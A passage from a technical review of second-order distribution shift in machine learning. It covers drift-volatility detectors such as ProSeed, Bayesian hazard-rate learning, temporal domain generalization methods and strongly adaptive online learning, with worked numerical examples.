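Consider the intervals 100, 100, 100, 300, 300, 300. The drifts have become three times less frequent, but a buffer of three intervals has these variances as it moves along:

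| Buffer | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100, 100, 300 | 167 | 13,333 |
| 100, 300, 300 | 233 | 13,333 |
| 300, 300, 300 | 300 | 0 |

The buffer's variance is high only while it holds intervals from both before and after the change. Once all its intervals are 300, the variance returns to zero, as it was when they were all 100. Real intervals vary a little, so suppose the intervals around 100 and those around 300 each have a variance of 100. The ratio of the two variances is then about 1, and the test detects nothing. When the buffer holds intervals from both groups, the ratio is more than 100.

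The reservoir gives the test more time to detect a change. If the reservoir contains both short and long intervals, its variance is high, and a buffer with only long intervals brings the ratio below $1 - \beta$. But the test still depends on either the buffer or the reservoir containing intervals from both before and after the change.

The same arithmetic explains why a steady slowdown is difficult to detect. Any three successive intervals in the sequence 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 have a variance of 100, so comparing adjacent windows does not reveal the slowdown. A reservoir that spans a longer period can help because its intervals vary more. By contrast, a change from 100, 100, 100 to 50, 100, 150 raises the variance but leaves the average frequency the same. The method would report a volatility shift even though the drifts have only become less regular.

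The results also depend on the drift detector. Chen, Koh and Riddle (2016), in *Proactive Drift Detection*, ran four detectors on a real stream of sensor readings, where the true number of drifts is unknown. DDM found 197 drifts and ADWIN2 found 3,348. In a simulated stream whose error rate alternated between 20% and 80%, DDM found almost exactly half of the drifts, presumably because it responds only when the error rises. A volatility detector that used its output would measure about half the true frequency.

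A slow detector can be even more misleading. Seed, which Huang and colleagues introduced with their method, took about 480 steps to detect gradual changes in one of Chen's simulated streams. If such changes started to come every 100 steps, Seed would probably miss many of them, and measured volatility could fall while true volatility rose.

Volatility shifts seem to occur outside simulations. *Using Volatility in Concept Drift Detection and Capturing Recurrent Concept Drift* (Koh, 2017) reports between 20 and 30 in each of three real datasets of sensor readings, forest types and poker hands. The detectors found between 1,150 and 2,611 change points in each dataset. These counts have no independent check, so some of the shifts may reflect drift detector errors.

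### Predicting the next drift from past volatility

If volatility follows a recurring pattern, a detector can use that pattern to predict when the next drift will come. *Drift detection using stream volatility* (Huang, Koh and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early version of this idea. According to Chen, the method uses the stream's average drift rate to estimate the chance of a drift and adjusts the detection threshold accordingly. The average predicts the next drift poorly if the rate keeps changing. For example, a stream that alternates between intervals of 100 and 300 between drifts may never have an interval close to 200.

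Chen and colleagues instead learn how one rate follows another. Their method begins with the change points that Seed finds:

1. Use the volatility detector to find shifts in the intervals.
2. At each shift, store a sample of the recent intervals, without outliers, as a "volatility pattern". Also record how long the pattern lasted.
3. Compare the new pattern with the stored ones by a statistical test, and merge it with any that matches.
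4. Record which pattern followed which, and use the counts as transition probabilities.
5. Predict the next drift from the intervals in the patterns that are likely to follow.

For the intervals 100, 100, 100, 300, 300, 300, 300, 400, the volatility detector may report a shift at step 600, after the first interval of 300. The method then stores the pattern {100, 100, 100}. At step 1,900, after the interval of 400, it stores {300, 300, 300} and records a transition from the 100-step pattern to the 300-step one. If the sequence later returns to intervals of 100, the method can predict that intervals of 300 will follow.

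Their detector, ProSeed, uses these predictions to choose where to test for drift. It divides the classifier's record of correct and wrong answers into blocks and tests whether the error rate differs across block boundaries. It merges blocks between predicted drifts, which leaves fewer boundaries where a false alarm could occur, but keeps blocks separate at the predicted times. It also stops merging after the last predicted time so that it can still detect a late drift.

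Chen tested ProSeed on simulated streams with 10,000 drift points each, averaging the results over 100 runs. The frequency of drift followed a repeating cycle of patterns, though sometimes a different pattern came next. In the error-rate streams, the simulated classifier's error rate jumped between 20% and 80%. In the threshold streams, a cutoff in the labelling rule moved slightly. In the circle streams, the labels depended on whether a point lay inside a circle whose radius changed gradually.

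| Stream and change in volatility | Drifts found: Seed | Drifts found: ProSeed | False alarms: Seed | False alarms: ProSeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, sudden | 9,999 | 9,999 | 213 | 33 |
| Error rate, progressive | 9,999 | 9,999 | 211 | 44 |
| Threshold, sudden | 9,997 | 9,895 | 166 | 37 |
| Threshold, progressive | 9,997 | 9,820 | 169 | 13 |
| Circle, sudden | 9,994 | 9,714 | 482 | 271 |
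| Circle, progressive | 9,998 | 9,274 | 532 | 10 |

ProSeed reduced false alarms in every stream. In the error-rate streams, this had almost no downside. In the circle stream with progressive changes, ProSeed avoided 522 false alarms but missed 724 more real drifts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each error is. A false alarm may make a system discard a good model and retrain, while a missed drift leaves an outdated model in use.

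In the real sensor stream, ProSeed reported 952 drifts and Seed reported 1,152. Chen and colleagues suggest that ProSeed may have avoided false alarms here too, but there is no record of the true drifts, so the 200 extra drifts that Seed reported could equally have been real.

### When the volatility trend does not recur

All the simulated trends are cyclic, so these experiments don't measure what happens when an old trend ends for good. Chen did test a smaller disturbance by replacing a tenth of the transitions with random ones. In a cycle of three patterns with 500 transitions, the average number the method recovered fell from 498 to 474. In a cycle of ten patterns, it fell from 482 to 434.

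Irregular intervals hurt performance more. When the patterns were centred on intervals of 100, 200 and 300, random variation with a standard deviation of 50 made them overlap, and the method then recovered only 231 of the 500 transitions.

It also records transitions that never happened. In the undisturbed three-pattern cycle, it added 604 false transitions to the 498 real ones, mostly from a pattern to itself, because the volatility detector raised false alarms. When each pattern lasted 500 drifts instead of 100, false transitions rose to 1,747. Chen and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors by considering several likely next patterns instead of only the most probable one.

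ProSeed's design suggests that it could be slow to adapt to an entirely new drift frequency. Suppose it has learned intervals of 100 and 300 steps, and the drifts start to come every 200 steps. It predicts drifts 100 and 300 steps after the last one and merges the blocks in between. With no boundary to test at step 200, it would probably find the drift only around step 300, halfway to the next one. Seed, which still supplies the intervals, could find the drifts sooner. But in Chen's worked example, the method stores a pattern only when the next volatility shift ends it, so a new frequency that persisted might stay out of the predictions for a long time, unless a false alarm caused the method to store it.

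Chen acknowledges that the method assumes periods of stable volatility and may not work well when the drift rate fluctuates often. She suggests using predictions only after a pattern has appeared several times, and searching at regular intervals when the rate is unstable. In one test, ProSeed made no predictions during the first 1,000 drifts while it learned the cycle. This delay reduced later false alarms by a further 4% to 65%, depending on the stream. The cycle still didn't change during this test.

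### Inferring the frequency of change points

Bayesian methods can estimate how often change points occur without storing a list of past patterns. They use a hazard rate $h$, the probability that a change point occurs at any given step. If $h = 0.01$, change points are 100 steps apart on average.

*A Doubly Stochastic Change Point Detection Algorithm for Noisy Biological Signals* describes the standard method, which it credits to Adams and MacKay. The method assigns a probability to every possible run length, meaning the time since the last change point. Each run length gives a different prediction of the next observation. When the observation arrives, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the run lengths whose predictions fit it well. Every run then either continues, with probability $1 - h$, or ends in a change point, with probability $h$.

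This version needs a value for $h$. If $h$ is too low, the method treats the first observations after a real change as noise and reacts late. If it is too high, the method flags noise as change points and keeps discarding useful data. When volatility shifts, a well-chosen $h$ can become too low or too high.

*Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) extended the method to infer $h$ from the data along with the change points. The inferred change points inform the estimate of $h$, which in turn helps the method judge whether a surprising observation is a change point. Wilson and colleagues report that the extended method can identify change points effectively in artificial and real data with complex hazard rates.

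A learner that treats the unknown $h$ as constant adapts too slowly when the frequency changes. Suppose the intervals are again 100, 100, 100, 300, 300, 300, and the learner can see the change points directly. If it starts with all values of $h$ equally likely, its estimate after $a$ changes in $n$ steps is $(a+1)/(n+2)$. This is 0.013 after the three short intervals. After all six it is 0.0058, well above the rate of 0.0033 over the last three intervals, because the estimate averages the old frequency with the new one.

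*Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* uses a model that allows the frequency to change as well. In its task, people hear tones from the left or the right and have to predict the next one. One side is the current source and produces 80% of the tones. The source switches sides with probability $H$, the hazard rate. At each trial, $H$ keeps its previous value with probability $1 - K$, and with probability $K$ the model draws a new value from a fixed distribution. An ideal learner tracks the probabilities of both the source and the hazard rate:

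$$\Pr(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, H_t) = \begin{cases} 1 - H_t & \text{if } z_t = z_{t-1} \\ H_t & \text{if } z_t \neq z_{t-1}. \end{cases}$$

Here $z_t$ is the source at trial $t$. A volatility shift is a new draw of $H$, so the learner can give less weight to evidence from before the shift. The new frequency can differ from all past ones, as long as the fixed distribution gives it some probability.

Even so, the learner needs time to recognise the new frequency. Under a hazard rate of $h$, the next change point comes after exactly 300 steps with probability $h(1-h)^{299}$, which is about 2.5 times as high for $h = 1/300$ as for $h = 1/100$. A single interval of 300 is therefore weak evidence that the drifts have become less frequent, while three in a row favour the lower rate by about 15 to 1. The variance test can react after the first long interval because it compares that interval with the very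 regular ones before it. A constant hazard rate implies irregular intervals, so one long gap is less surprising. The standard method can also represent regular intervals if its hazard depends on the time since the last change point.

The learner in the tone task still needs a value for $K$, the probability that the frequency changes. If $K$ is too low, the learner keeps relying on the old frequency after a volatility shift, and if $K$ is too high, it discards useful evidence about a frequency that hasn't changed.

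## Changes in the order and trend of shifts

Change points can move to new positions in a stream without becoming more or less frequent, and a steady drift can reverse direction without slowing down. These changes of order matter for a learner that predicts a switch at a certain time or extrapolates a trend.

### Expecting a switch at a certain time

Suppose a learner has to predict coin tosses, and a different coin comes into play every 20 tosses. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, a standard estimate of the chance of heads, the KT estimator, is

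$$\frac{h + 1/2}{n + 1}.$$

After 18 heads in 20 tosses, the estimate is 0.88. A learner given the schedule then resets its counts to zero, which returns the estimate to 0.5.

If a predictor gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred, its loss is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Regret here is its expected loss minus that of a predictor that knows the coin. On toss 21, the regret in bits is:

| | Counts kept | Counts reset |
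|---|---|---|
| Same coin, 90% heads | 0.003 | 0.53 |
| New coin, 10% heads | 2.31 | 0.53 |

A well-timed reset reduces the loss by 1.78 bits. If the coin hasn't changed, the reset discards good data and adds about half a bit of loss on the next toss alone. A switch that comes off schedule adds even more, because the learner still predicts from its old counts.

### Networks trained on one rule for change points

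*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neural networks learn such expectations from data. Each training sequence had 256 binary digits, divided at hidden change points into segments with different probabilities of a 1. The networks read the digits one by one and predicted the next. Their weights stayed fixed after training, so they could adjust to a new segment only through their memory of earlier digits.

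Four rules placed the change points:

- Fixed period: a change comes every 20 steps.
- Random lengths: each segment has a random length from 1 to 256, with all lengths equally likely.
- Halving: a coin toss decides whether there is a change at the midpoint. If there is, further tosses decide whether each half has a change at its own midpoint, and so on.
- LIN: change points can fall anywhere, with probabilities taken from an existing prediction algorithm of the same name.

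The halving rule produces four change points per sequence on average. A change point occurs at step 128 with probability 1/2, and at each of steps 64 and 192 with probability 1/4.

Exact Bayesian predictors exist for the last two rules. Partition tree weighting (PTW), the predictor for halving, includes every placement of change points that the rule allows and gives more weight to those that fit the digits so far. LIN does the same for the other rule. For the fixed period, the benchmark was a KT estimator that was given the change points and reset at each one.

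In theory, training should push a network towards these predictors. The rule is part of the meta-distribution that supplies the training sequences, and only the Bayesian predictor for that meta-distribution minimizes expected loss. Sequences that the rule never produces do not affect the training loss.

Genewein and colleagues trained five kinds of network, including transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with memory cells), ten times each and tested them on 10,000 new sequences from the same rule. The best run of each kind was close to the optimum, although the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error under halving. Under LIN, every run matched the exact predictor almost perfectly. With the fixed period, the networks learned to anticipate the switches and generally did as well as the estimator that was given the switch points. No exact predictor is known for random lengths,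 but networks trained on that rule outperformed LIN there.

The researchers then tested the networks trained on the halving rule on sequences with random segment lengths. The better a network had fitted the halving rule, the less robust it seemed to the new rule. PTW, the exact optimum for halving, did slightly worse than the networks. A network that fits the halving rule less closely probably also depends on it less. The evidence is limited to five architectures and one change of rule. The networks trained on LIN all performed about as well as exact LIN.

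The coin example suggests that a different rule would reduce performance most in networks trained on the fixed period, but Genewein and colleagues did not report results for this case.

They also tested the halving networks on sequences of up to 4,096 steps. All the networks fell further behind PTW as the sequences grew, though the two LSTM variants fell behind least. Longer sequences also move the most likely change point, which is at step 256 in a 512-step sequence instead of step 128 as in training. In one 512-step sequence with no change points, an LSTM fell behind PTW mostly around steps 128 and 384. Its training sequences had changed most often at step 128. When a change did come at step 256, the networks gave it too little probability. The transformer also predicted poorly from step 256 onwards, so length itself seems to have been part of the problem.

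A network can also learn to expect no switches at all. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences whose tokens each had two independent parts. Each part followed its own table of transition probabilities, which stayed the same throughout the sequence. In one test, both tables changed after 256 tokens. At token 1,024, the transformer's regret was still 0.350 bits per token higher than it would have been without the switch, close to the 0.345 bits they had predicted from the Bayesian predictor for unchanging tables. Both predictors kept using evidence from the old tables long after it became misleading.

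*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a robustness theorem for learned predictors that limits reweighting by assuming no environment becomes more than $C$ times as likely as in training. A change of order can easily break this limit. The halving rule can never produce a sequence whose only change point is at step 100, because it must place one at step 128 first. Random segment lengths can produce such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't apply to a change from the halving rule to random segment lengths.

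### Forecasting the next model

In temporal domain generalization, environments arrive in time order. The developer has data from past environments and wants a model for a future one, but has no data from it. Many methods fit a pattern to how the best model parameters have changed over time, then extrapolate it.

A recent example is FreKoo++, which Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, built as follows:

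1. Fit a separate set of model parameters to each past environment, such as one year of photographs.
2. Compress each set of parameters into a code $z(t)$ of 32 numbers.
3. Describe the path of the code over time as a sum of waves:

$$z(t) = \sum_k e^{\sigma_k t}\,[\,p_k \cos(\omega_k t) - q_k \sin(\omega_k t)\,].$$

4. Give each wave a weight between 0 and 1. Slow, persistent waves get a high weight and count mostly towards the lasting part of the path. Fast or fading waves count mostly towards the transient part.
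5. To forecast, extend the lasting part to the future date, hold the transient part at its last observed value, and convert the resulting code back into model parameters.

The vectors $p_k$ and $q_k$ set the size of each wave, $\omega_k$ sets how fast it oscillates, and $\sigma_k$ sets how fast it grows or decays. When $\omega_k = 0$, the wave becomes a plain trend. The formula works for any time $t$, so the past environments don't have to be evenly spaced.

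The method learns the parameters, codes, waves and weights together. It penalises growth in the lasting waves because a growing wave would soon dominate a long forecast. It also penalises large transient waves because they are likely to be noise.

Yu and colleagues trained on about the earliest 70% of the environments in each dataset and tested on the rest. The two synthetic datasets consist of a pair of crescent-shaped point clouds ("moons") and images of digits, both of which rotate by 18 degrees per time unit. The moons, digits and yearbook rows give error in per cent, and the cyclone and house price rows give the mean absolute error. The flu row gives the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better there.

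| Dataset | All past data pooled | Latest environment only | Best earlier method | FreKoo++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating moons | 13.5 | 55.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Rotating digits | 6.6 | 74.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Yearbook portraits, 1930–2013 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Flu risk from tweets (AUC) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Cyclone wind intensity | 18.7 | 22.3 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| House prices | 19.9 | 20.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 |

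FreKoo++ was the best method on all six datasets, though its lead on the last three was small. The model trained on the latest environment is a weak baseline because it has only one environment's data. The comparison doesn't include a learner trained on a well-chosen window of recent data.

The rotation tests are also easier than they look, because a full turn takes 20 time units and the training period covers about 35. Every orientation has already appeared in training, so the forecaster only has to predict when it will return. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) uses a harder version, in which the training data cover three quarters of a single turn and the test orientations are new. Its method, LoTiC, works with models of up to 8 billion parameters and reached over 97% accuracy on the moons, but the rotation still continued at the same 18 degrees per step.

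FreKoo++ also did well on seven datasets with evenly spaced environments, beating its predecessor, FreKoo, on five of them. FreKoo did better on electricity demand, with an error of 9.2% against 10.1%, and on a second set of house prices.

Yu and colleagues report no test that deliberately breaks a trend. Some of the real datasets may contain breaks, but the results don't separate them. The theory doesn't cover breaks either, because the error bound assumes the true path follows the same waves after training ends. If none of the waves grow, the bound on the forecast error rises only linearly with time. For example, a forecast with a 1% error in rotation speed would be 2.7 degrees off after 15 time units.

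If the rotation reversed at the end of training, the error of a forecaster that had learned the old rotation perfectly would grow by 36 degrees per time unit. After five units, its forecast would be off by 180 degrees, while a model that stayed at the last observed orientation would be off by only 90 degrees.

### Do real trends continue?

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested simple forecasts on news articles, academic papers, satellite images and yearbook portraits. One method continues the latest change in the model's parameters $\theta$:

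$$\theta_{next} = \theta_t + \alpha(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the parameters another step of the same size, $\alpha = 0$ keeps the latest model, and a negative $\alpha$ moves the parameters back towards the previous model.

None of the methods, including this one, consistently beat the latest model. For news summarisation, Madaan and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ using future data, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The best value kept changing and was often below 1 or even negative, so continuing the trend at its full rate would often have made the model worse.

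This doesn't prove that the news itself kept reversing direction. Different parameters can produce the same predictions, and training adds random variation, so the difference between two successive models may be mostly noise. Madaan and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each month's training from the previous month's model. They left out forecasters that learn a curved path, which they considered impractical for large models. Their results count against simple extrapolation on real data but don't directly contradict the results for FreKoo++.

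### Weighting past data under an assumed drift model

A more cautious learner makes no forecast and only decides how much weight each past period should get. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive the best weights under a particular model of drift. The learner minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k \cdot (\text{average loss on the data from } k \text{ periods ago}),$$

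where the weights $\beta_k$ are never negative and add up to one.

In the drift model, each period's distribution is a random distortion of one unknown parent distribution. The model divides the parent into many small pieces and multiplies the probability of each piece by a random factor $W$ with a mean of one. The factors can be correlated over time, but the correlation between two periods must depend only on how far apart they are. This property, weak stationarity, means the pattern of drift stays the same.

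For large datasets, the expected excess loss in the next period, $T+1$, is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(W_{T+1} - \sum_k \beta_k W_{T+1-k}\Big)^2\Big] + \sum_k \beta_k^2\, r_k.$$

The first term measures how badly the weighted mix of past distributions matches the next one. The second term is sampling noise, and $r_k$ is large when period $k$ has few examples. Choosing the weights involves the same trade-off as choosing a window, except that the weights can fade gradually.

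Three common practices are optimal in special cases. If sampling noise dominates, the learner should pool all the data equally. If the shifts dominate and each factor depends only on its previous value, with correlation $\varphi$, the learner should give the latest period a weight of $\varphi$ and divide the rest equally among all periods, including the latest. With $\varphi = 0.8$ and 20 periods, the latest period gets 81% and each of the others gets 1%. If the random disturbances also carry over from one period to the next, the best weights can decay exponentially with age.

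Jeong and colleagues tested their method, RIDER, on yearbook portraits, with those from before 1970 for training and later ones for testing. They used RIDER to retrain the last layer of networks trained with 11 existing methods, and accuracy rose for ten of the methods. For ordinary training, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. They also predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices. RIDER beat equal weights and a ten-week window but was no better than standard exponential weights.

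RIDER is meant for the random shifts that remain after a developer has accounted for trends and seasons. The main experiments don't separately test what happens when a trend breaks. The stock data run from 2005 to 2012 and include the 2007–08 financial crisis, but the reported comparison combines all the weeks. The method re-estimated its weights every week, so it could have responded to the crisis, but the combined results don't show how quickly or how well.

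### A threshold that rises and then falls

Suppose a classifier has to flag every score above a threshold, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the classifier's threshold is 4 points off, it gets 4% of cases wrong. The correct threshold starts at 40 in week 1, rises by 2 points a week to 50 in week 6, and then falls by 2 points a week.

At the end of each week, the learners find out what the correct threshold was. The forecaster fits a straight line to the last four thresholds and extends it by one week. The second learner uses the latest threshold. The third pools the data from the last four weeks, which here amounts to averaging the four thresholds. The table gives their thresholds, with the error in per cent in brackets:

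| Week | Correct threshold | Forecaster | Latest week | Four weeks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 48 (0) | 46 (2) | 43 (5) |
| 6 | 50 | 50 (0) | 48 (2) | 45 (5) |
| 7 | 48 | 52 (4) | 50 (2) | 47 (1) |
| 8 | 46 | 50 (4) | 48 (2) | 48 (2) |
| 9 | 44 | 46 (2) | 46 (2) | 48 (4) |
| 10 | 42 | 42 (0) | 44 (2) | 47 (5) |

The forecaster has no error while the trend lasts, but it has the largest error of the three in the first two weeks after the trend reverses. The learner that uses the latest week is always 2 points behind the threshold, whichever way the threshold moves. The pooled learner does best in week 7, but only because its estimate was so far behind that the threshold moved back to it.

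The drift rate is 2 points a week throughout, so a method that tunes its window to the drift rate would not change the window at the reversal.

The forecast equals the latest threshold, plus half the one before it, minus half the oldest of the four. The negative weight lets the forecast go beyond the range of past thresholds, to 52 in week 7. RIDER's weights can't be negative, so in this example its threshold would stay within that range. It couldn't overshoot the peak, but it would lag behind any steady trend.

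Using a longer history makes the forecast less sensitive to noise but slower to respond to a reversal. A forecaster that extended only the latest weekly change would recover faster than one that used four weeks, with an error of 4% in week 7 and none in week 8. But if each measured threshold had an independent random error, the variance of its forecast would be five times that of a single measurement, against 1.5 times for the four-week forecast.

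Forecasting is worthwhile only if trends last long enough. Without noise, each reversal adds a total of 10 percentage points to the four-week forecaster's error over three weeks. The learner that uses the latest week incurs 2 points of error every week, so the forecaster has less total error only if the threshold moves in one direction for more than five weeks at a time.

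## Whether a changing pattern can be treated as one larger fixed pattern

The forecaster overshot in week 7 because it extrapolated the threshold's rise. It could instead have assigned probabilities to trends of different lengths, including one that reversed after week 6. Perhaps a learner can handle every change of pattern this way, by treating it as part of a larger fixed pattern.

### The argument from a higher-level distribution

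As before, let $Q$ be the process that generates a sequence of environments. Let $R$ be a probability distribution over such processes. The argument has three steps:

1. We can describe any change in the pattern of shift as a draw of a new $Q$ from some $R$.
2. A learner that starts with the right $R$ as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule has the lowest possible expected loss.
3. Second-order shift is therefore ordinary uncertainty about which $Q$ generates the data, and it needs no special treatment.

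*Learning from Data Streams* writes ordinary drift in a similar form, $P_t \sim D(\mathcal{P})$, where $D$ is a distribution over all possible data distributions. The learner in the tone task applies the same idea one level up, by treating the frequency of switches as a draw from a fixed distribution.

A simple calculation supports the argument. Suppose the prior gives weight $w$ to the process that generates the data. The learner's probability for any sequence is a weighted average over processes, so it is at least $w$ times the probability under the true one. Its total loss is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true process, however long the sequence. If the prior gives daily alternation of fog and rain a weight of 10%, not knowing the pattern adds at most about 3.3 bits, and at a weight of one in a million it adds at most about 20. To cover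 a change partway through, the prior must also include processes that switch from four-day spells to daily alternation on a particular day. Spreading the weight evenly over 1,000 possible days raises the bound by about 10 bits.

### What counts as a fixed pattern

A changing pattern can always be described as one larger fixed pattern, but this is a weak claim. In *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) examine it for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time. Liu and colleagues show that the same bandit can count as both stationary and non-stationary under this definition.

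In their example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Action 2 has a hidden state of 0 or 1, and its reward equals that state. At each step, with probability $q$, a fair coin toss resets the state. If $q = 1$, we can describe action 2 as having a reward distribution that keeps switching between "always 0" and "always 1", or as a fair coin that never changes. The agent's experience is the same under both descriptions.

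Liu and colleagues therefore define stationarity by the rewards alone. A bandit is stationary if, for any sequence of actions, the joint distribution of the rewards doesn't depend on the time steps at which the agent takes them. With $q = 0.1$, action 2 pays 1 at two successive steps with probability 0.475, but at two steps 50 apart with probability 0.251. The spacing matters, so the bandit is non-stationary. In the theory of stochastic processes, "stationary" means only that the joint distribution stays the same when the whole sequence moves in time, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out. The three definitions classify the example differently:

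| A bandit is stationary if | $q = 1$ | $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward distribution never changes | Depends on the description | No |
| The timing of actions doesn't affect the joint distribution of rewards (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Moving the whole sequence in time leaves its joint distribution unchanged | Yes | Yes |

A changing bandit can have a fixed pattern in the sense given in the last row, where the state changes but the rule for redrawing it doesn't. If $q$ itself rises from 0.1 to 0.5, we can restore a fixed pattern by adding a rule for how $q$ changes.

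Liu and colleagues also note that every bandit has a trivial description, in which the reward distribution at each step puts all its probability on the reward that occurs. Such a description fits any history, but nobody can write it down until the rewards are known, so the existence of some $R$ doesn't help a learner predict anything.

*Learning from Data Streams* defines drift as unforeseeable change, so whether a change counts as drift depends on what the learner knows. A change from four-day spells to daily alternation isn't drift for someone who knows when it will happen. A change of pattern becomes ordinary uncertainty to the extent that someone foresaw it, which depends on the prior.

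### Where the prior comes from

Data from twenty hospitals give a developer twenty draws from $Q$, but only one draw of $Q$ from $R$. If $R$ assigns a probability of one half to some other pattern, a single draw misses it half the time. More hospitals under the same pattern don't help, just as more patients from one hospital can't replace data from others. Some streams do provide repeated draws from $R$. Koh's three datasets each had at least 20 apparent volatility shifts, enough to learn something about how the frequency of drift varies. But a road authority may change its definition of a vehicle only once in the life of a classifier, so the developer has to judge how much weight to give that event.

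The prior may also give zero weight to the process that generates the data. The limit of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits is then infinite, and the learner can only choose among wrong processes. The transformers that Feder and Urbanke trained on unchanging tables had this problem when the tables switched.

A broader prior helps up to a point. Suppose each day has either fog or rain, and a learner gives all $2^{100}$ sequences of 100 days the same weight. Its loss is then one bit per day on every sequence, the same as guessing. To predict better than that, it has to give some sequences more weight than others.

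$R$ could change too. We could then introduce a distribution over different versions of $R$, and another one above that. Each level has fewer observations than the one below, and a learner has to stop somewhere. The learner in the tone task stops at $K$, the probability that the frequency of switches changes. This is reasonable, but it assumes that $K$ stays fixed.

Even with the right prior, an optimal learner minimizes only its average loss over patterns, so it may do badly under a pattern with a weight of 5%, much as predictor A did in the tenth environment. The argument therefore works only for patterns that somebody thought of and weighted sensibly.

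### Assuming no pattern at all

Another response is to do without a prior and seek guarantees that hold for every possible sequence. No learner can guarantee a low loss on every sequence, so these guarantees limit regret, the learner's loss minus that of a comparison strategy. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the loss of choice $x$ at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $x_t$ be the learner's choice. There are three common versions:

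- Static regret compares the learner with the best single choice for the whole stream: $\sum_t \ell_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_t \ell_t(x)$.
- Dynamic regret compares it with a sequence of choices, here the best one at each step: $\sum_t \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_t \min_x \ell_t(x)$.
- Strongly adaptive regret is the largest static regret on any interval of a given length $\tau$: $\max_{|I| = \tau} \left[\sum_{t \in I} \ell_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t \in I} \ell_t(x)\right]$.

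Suppose the roadside camera has a fog setting and a rain setting. The right setting has a loss of 0 for the day and the wrong one has a loss of 1. A camera that always stays on the fog setting has these regrets over 100 days:

| | 50 days of fog, then 50 of rain | Fog and rain alternating daily |
|---|---|---|
| Static regret | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic regret | 50 | 50 |
| Strongly adaptive regret, $\tau = 50$ | 50 | 0 |

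The static regret is zero even though the camera is wrong on every rainy day, because no single setting would have done better. Strongly adaptive regret reveals the failure in the long rainy spell, but not under daily alternation, where either setting is wrong on half the days of any 50-day interval. As changes become more frequent, the best fixed choice performs worse, so a guarantee of doing nearly as well is less useful.

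Dynamic regret reveals the failure in both cases, but no learner can always keep it low. If a coin toss decides each day's weather, every learner is wrong half the time on average, while the comparison strategy is always right. High dynamic regret therefore doesn't prove that a learner is bad. In the bandit with $q = 1$, a strategy that knew the hidden state would earn 0.9 per step on average. Without that knowledge, an agent does best by always choosing action 1, which earns 0.8. As Liu and colleagues point out, this optimal agent has a dynamic regret of 0.1 per step forever.

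### Combining learners started at different times

Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, give a general way to keep regret low on every interval. Their method, SAOL, runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, each responsible for its own stretch of time:

1. Divide time into intervals of length 1, of length 2, of length 4 and so on, and start a new copy at the beginning of each interval.
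2. Give each new copy a small weight $\eta$, which is $1/\sqrt{|I|}$ for an interval of length $|I|$ but never more than 1/2.
3. At each step, pick an active copy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its choice.
4. Multiply each copy's weight by $1 + \eta r$, where $r$ is SAOL's loss minus that copy's loss.

On day 1,000, ten copies are active. The oldest started on day 512, others on days 768, 896, 960 and 992, and the newest that day. If the pattern changed on day 960, the copy from that day has learned only from the new pattern. It soon makes better choices than the older copies, so SAOL gives it more weight. SAOL doesn't need to detect the change or be told how often changes occur, because it always has copies with short, medium and long histories. The windows that adapt to an unknown drift rate rely on a similar range of histories.

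For many problems, the regret of SAOL on any interval $I$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{|I|}$, which is close to the best possible even for a learner that faces only that interval. But the constants are large. One term in the bound is $40\log(s+1)\sqrt{|I|}$, where $s$ is the last step of the interval. If the interval ends at step one million and is shorter than 300,000 steps, this term alone exceeds the interval's length. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows but gives no useful guarantee for a period of a few days.

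Strongly adaptive learners can also have low dynamic regret if change is slow. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) measures the total change $V$ by adding up the largest change in any choice's loss at each step. Within a short interval, the losses change little, so one fixed choice does nearly as well as switching to the best choice at every step. The interval length involves the same trade-off as the window length, and the best length gives a dynamic regret of about $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. A strongly adaptive learner doesn't need $V$ in advance, because its guarantee holds for every interval length.

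The average regret per step is then about $(V/T)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, this is 0.1 if losses change by 0.001 per step and 0.2 if they change by 0.008.

### Learning only from the chosen action

SAOL requires knowing how every active copy would have done, but in a bandit problem the agent sees only the reward of its own choice. Daniely and colleagues prove that strongly adaptive learning is impossible in this setting. An unused action can become the best one unnoticed, so the agent has to keep trying it, and trying it often enough to catch every short period when it is best would give up too much reward. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves a similar impossibility for controlling a system whose changing dynamics are unknown.

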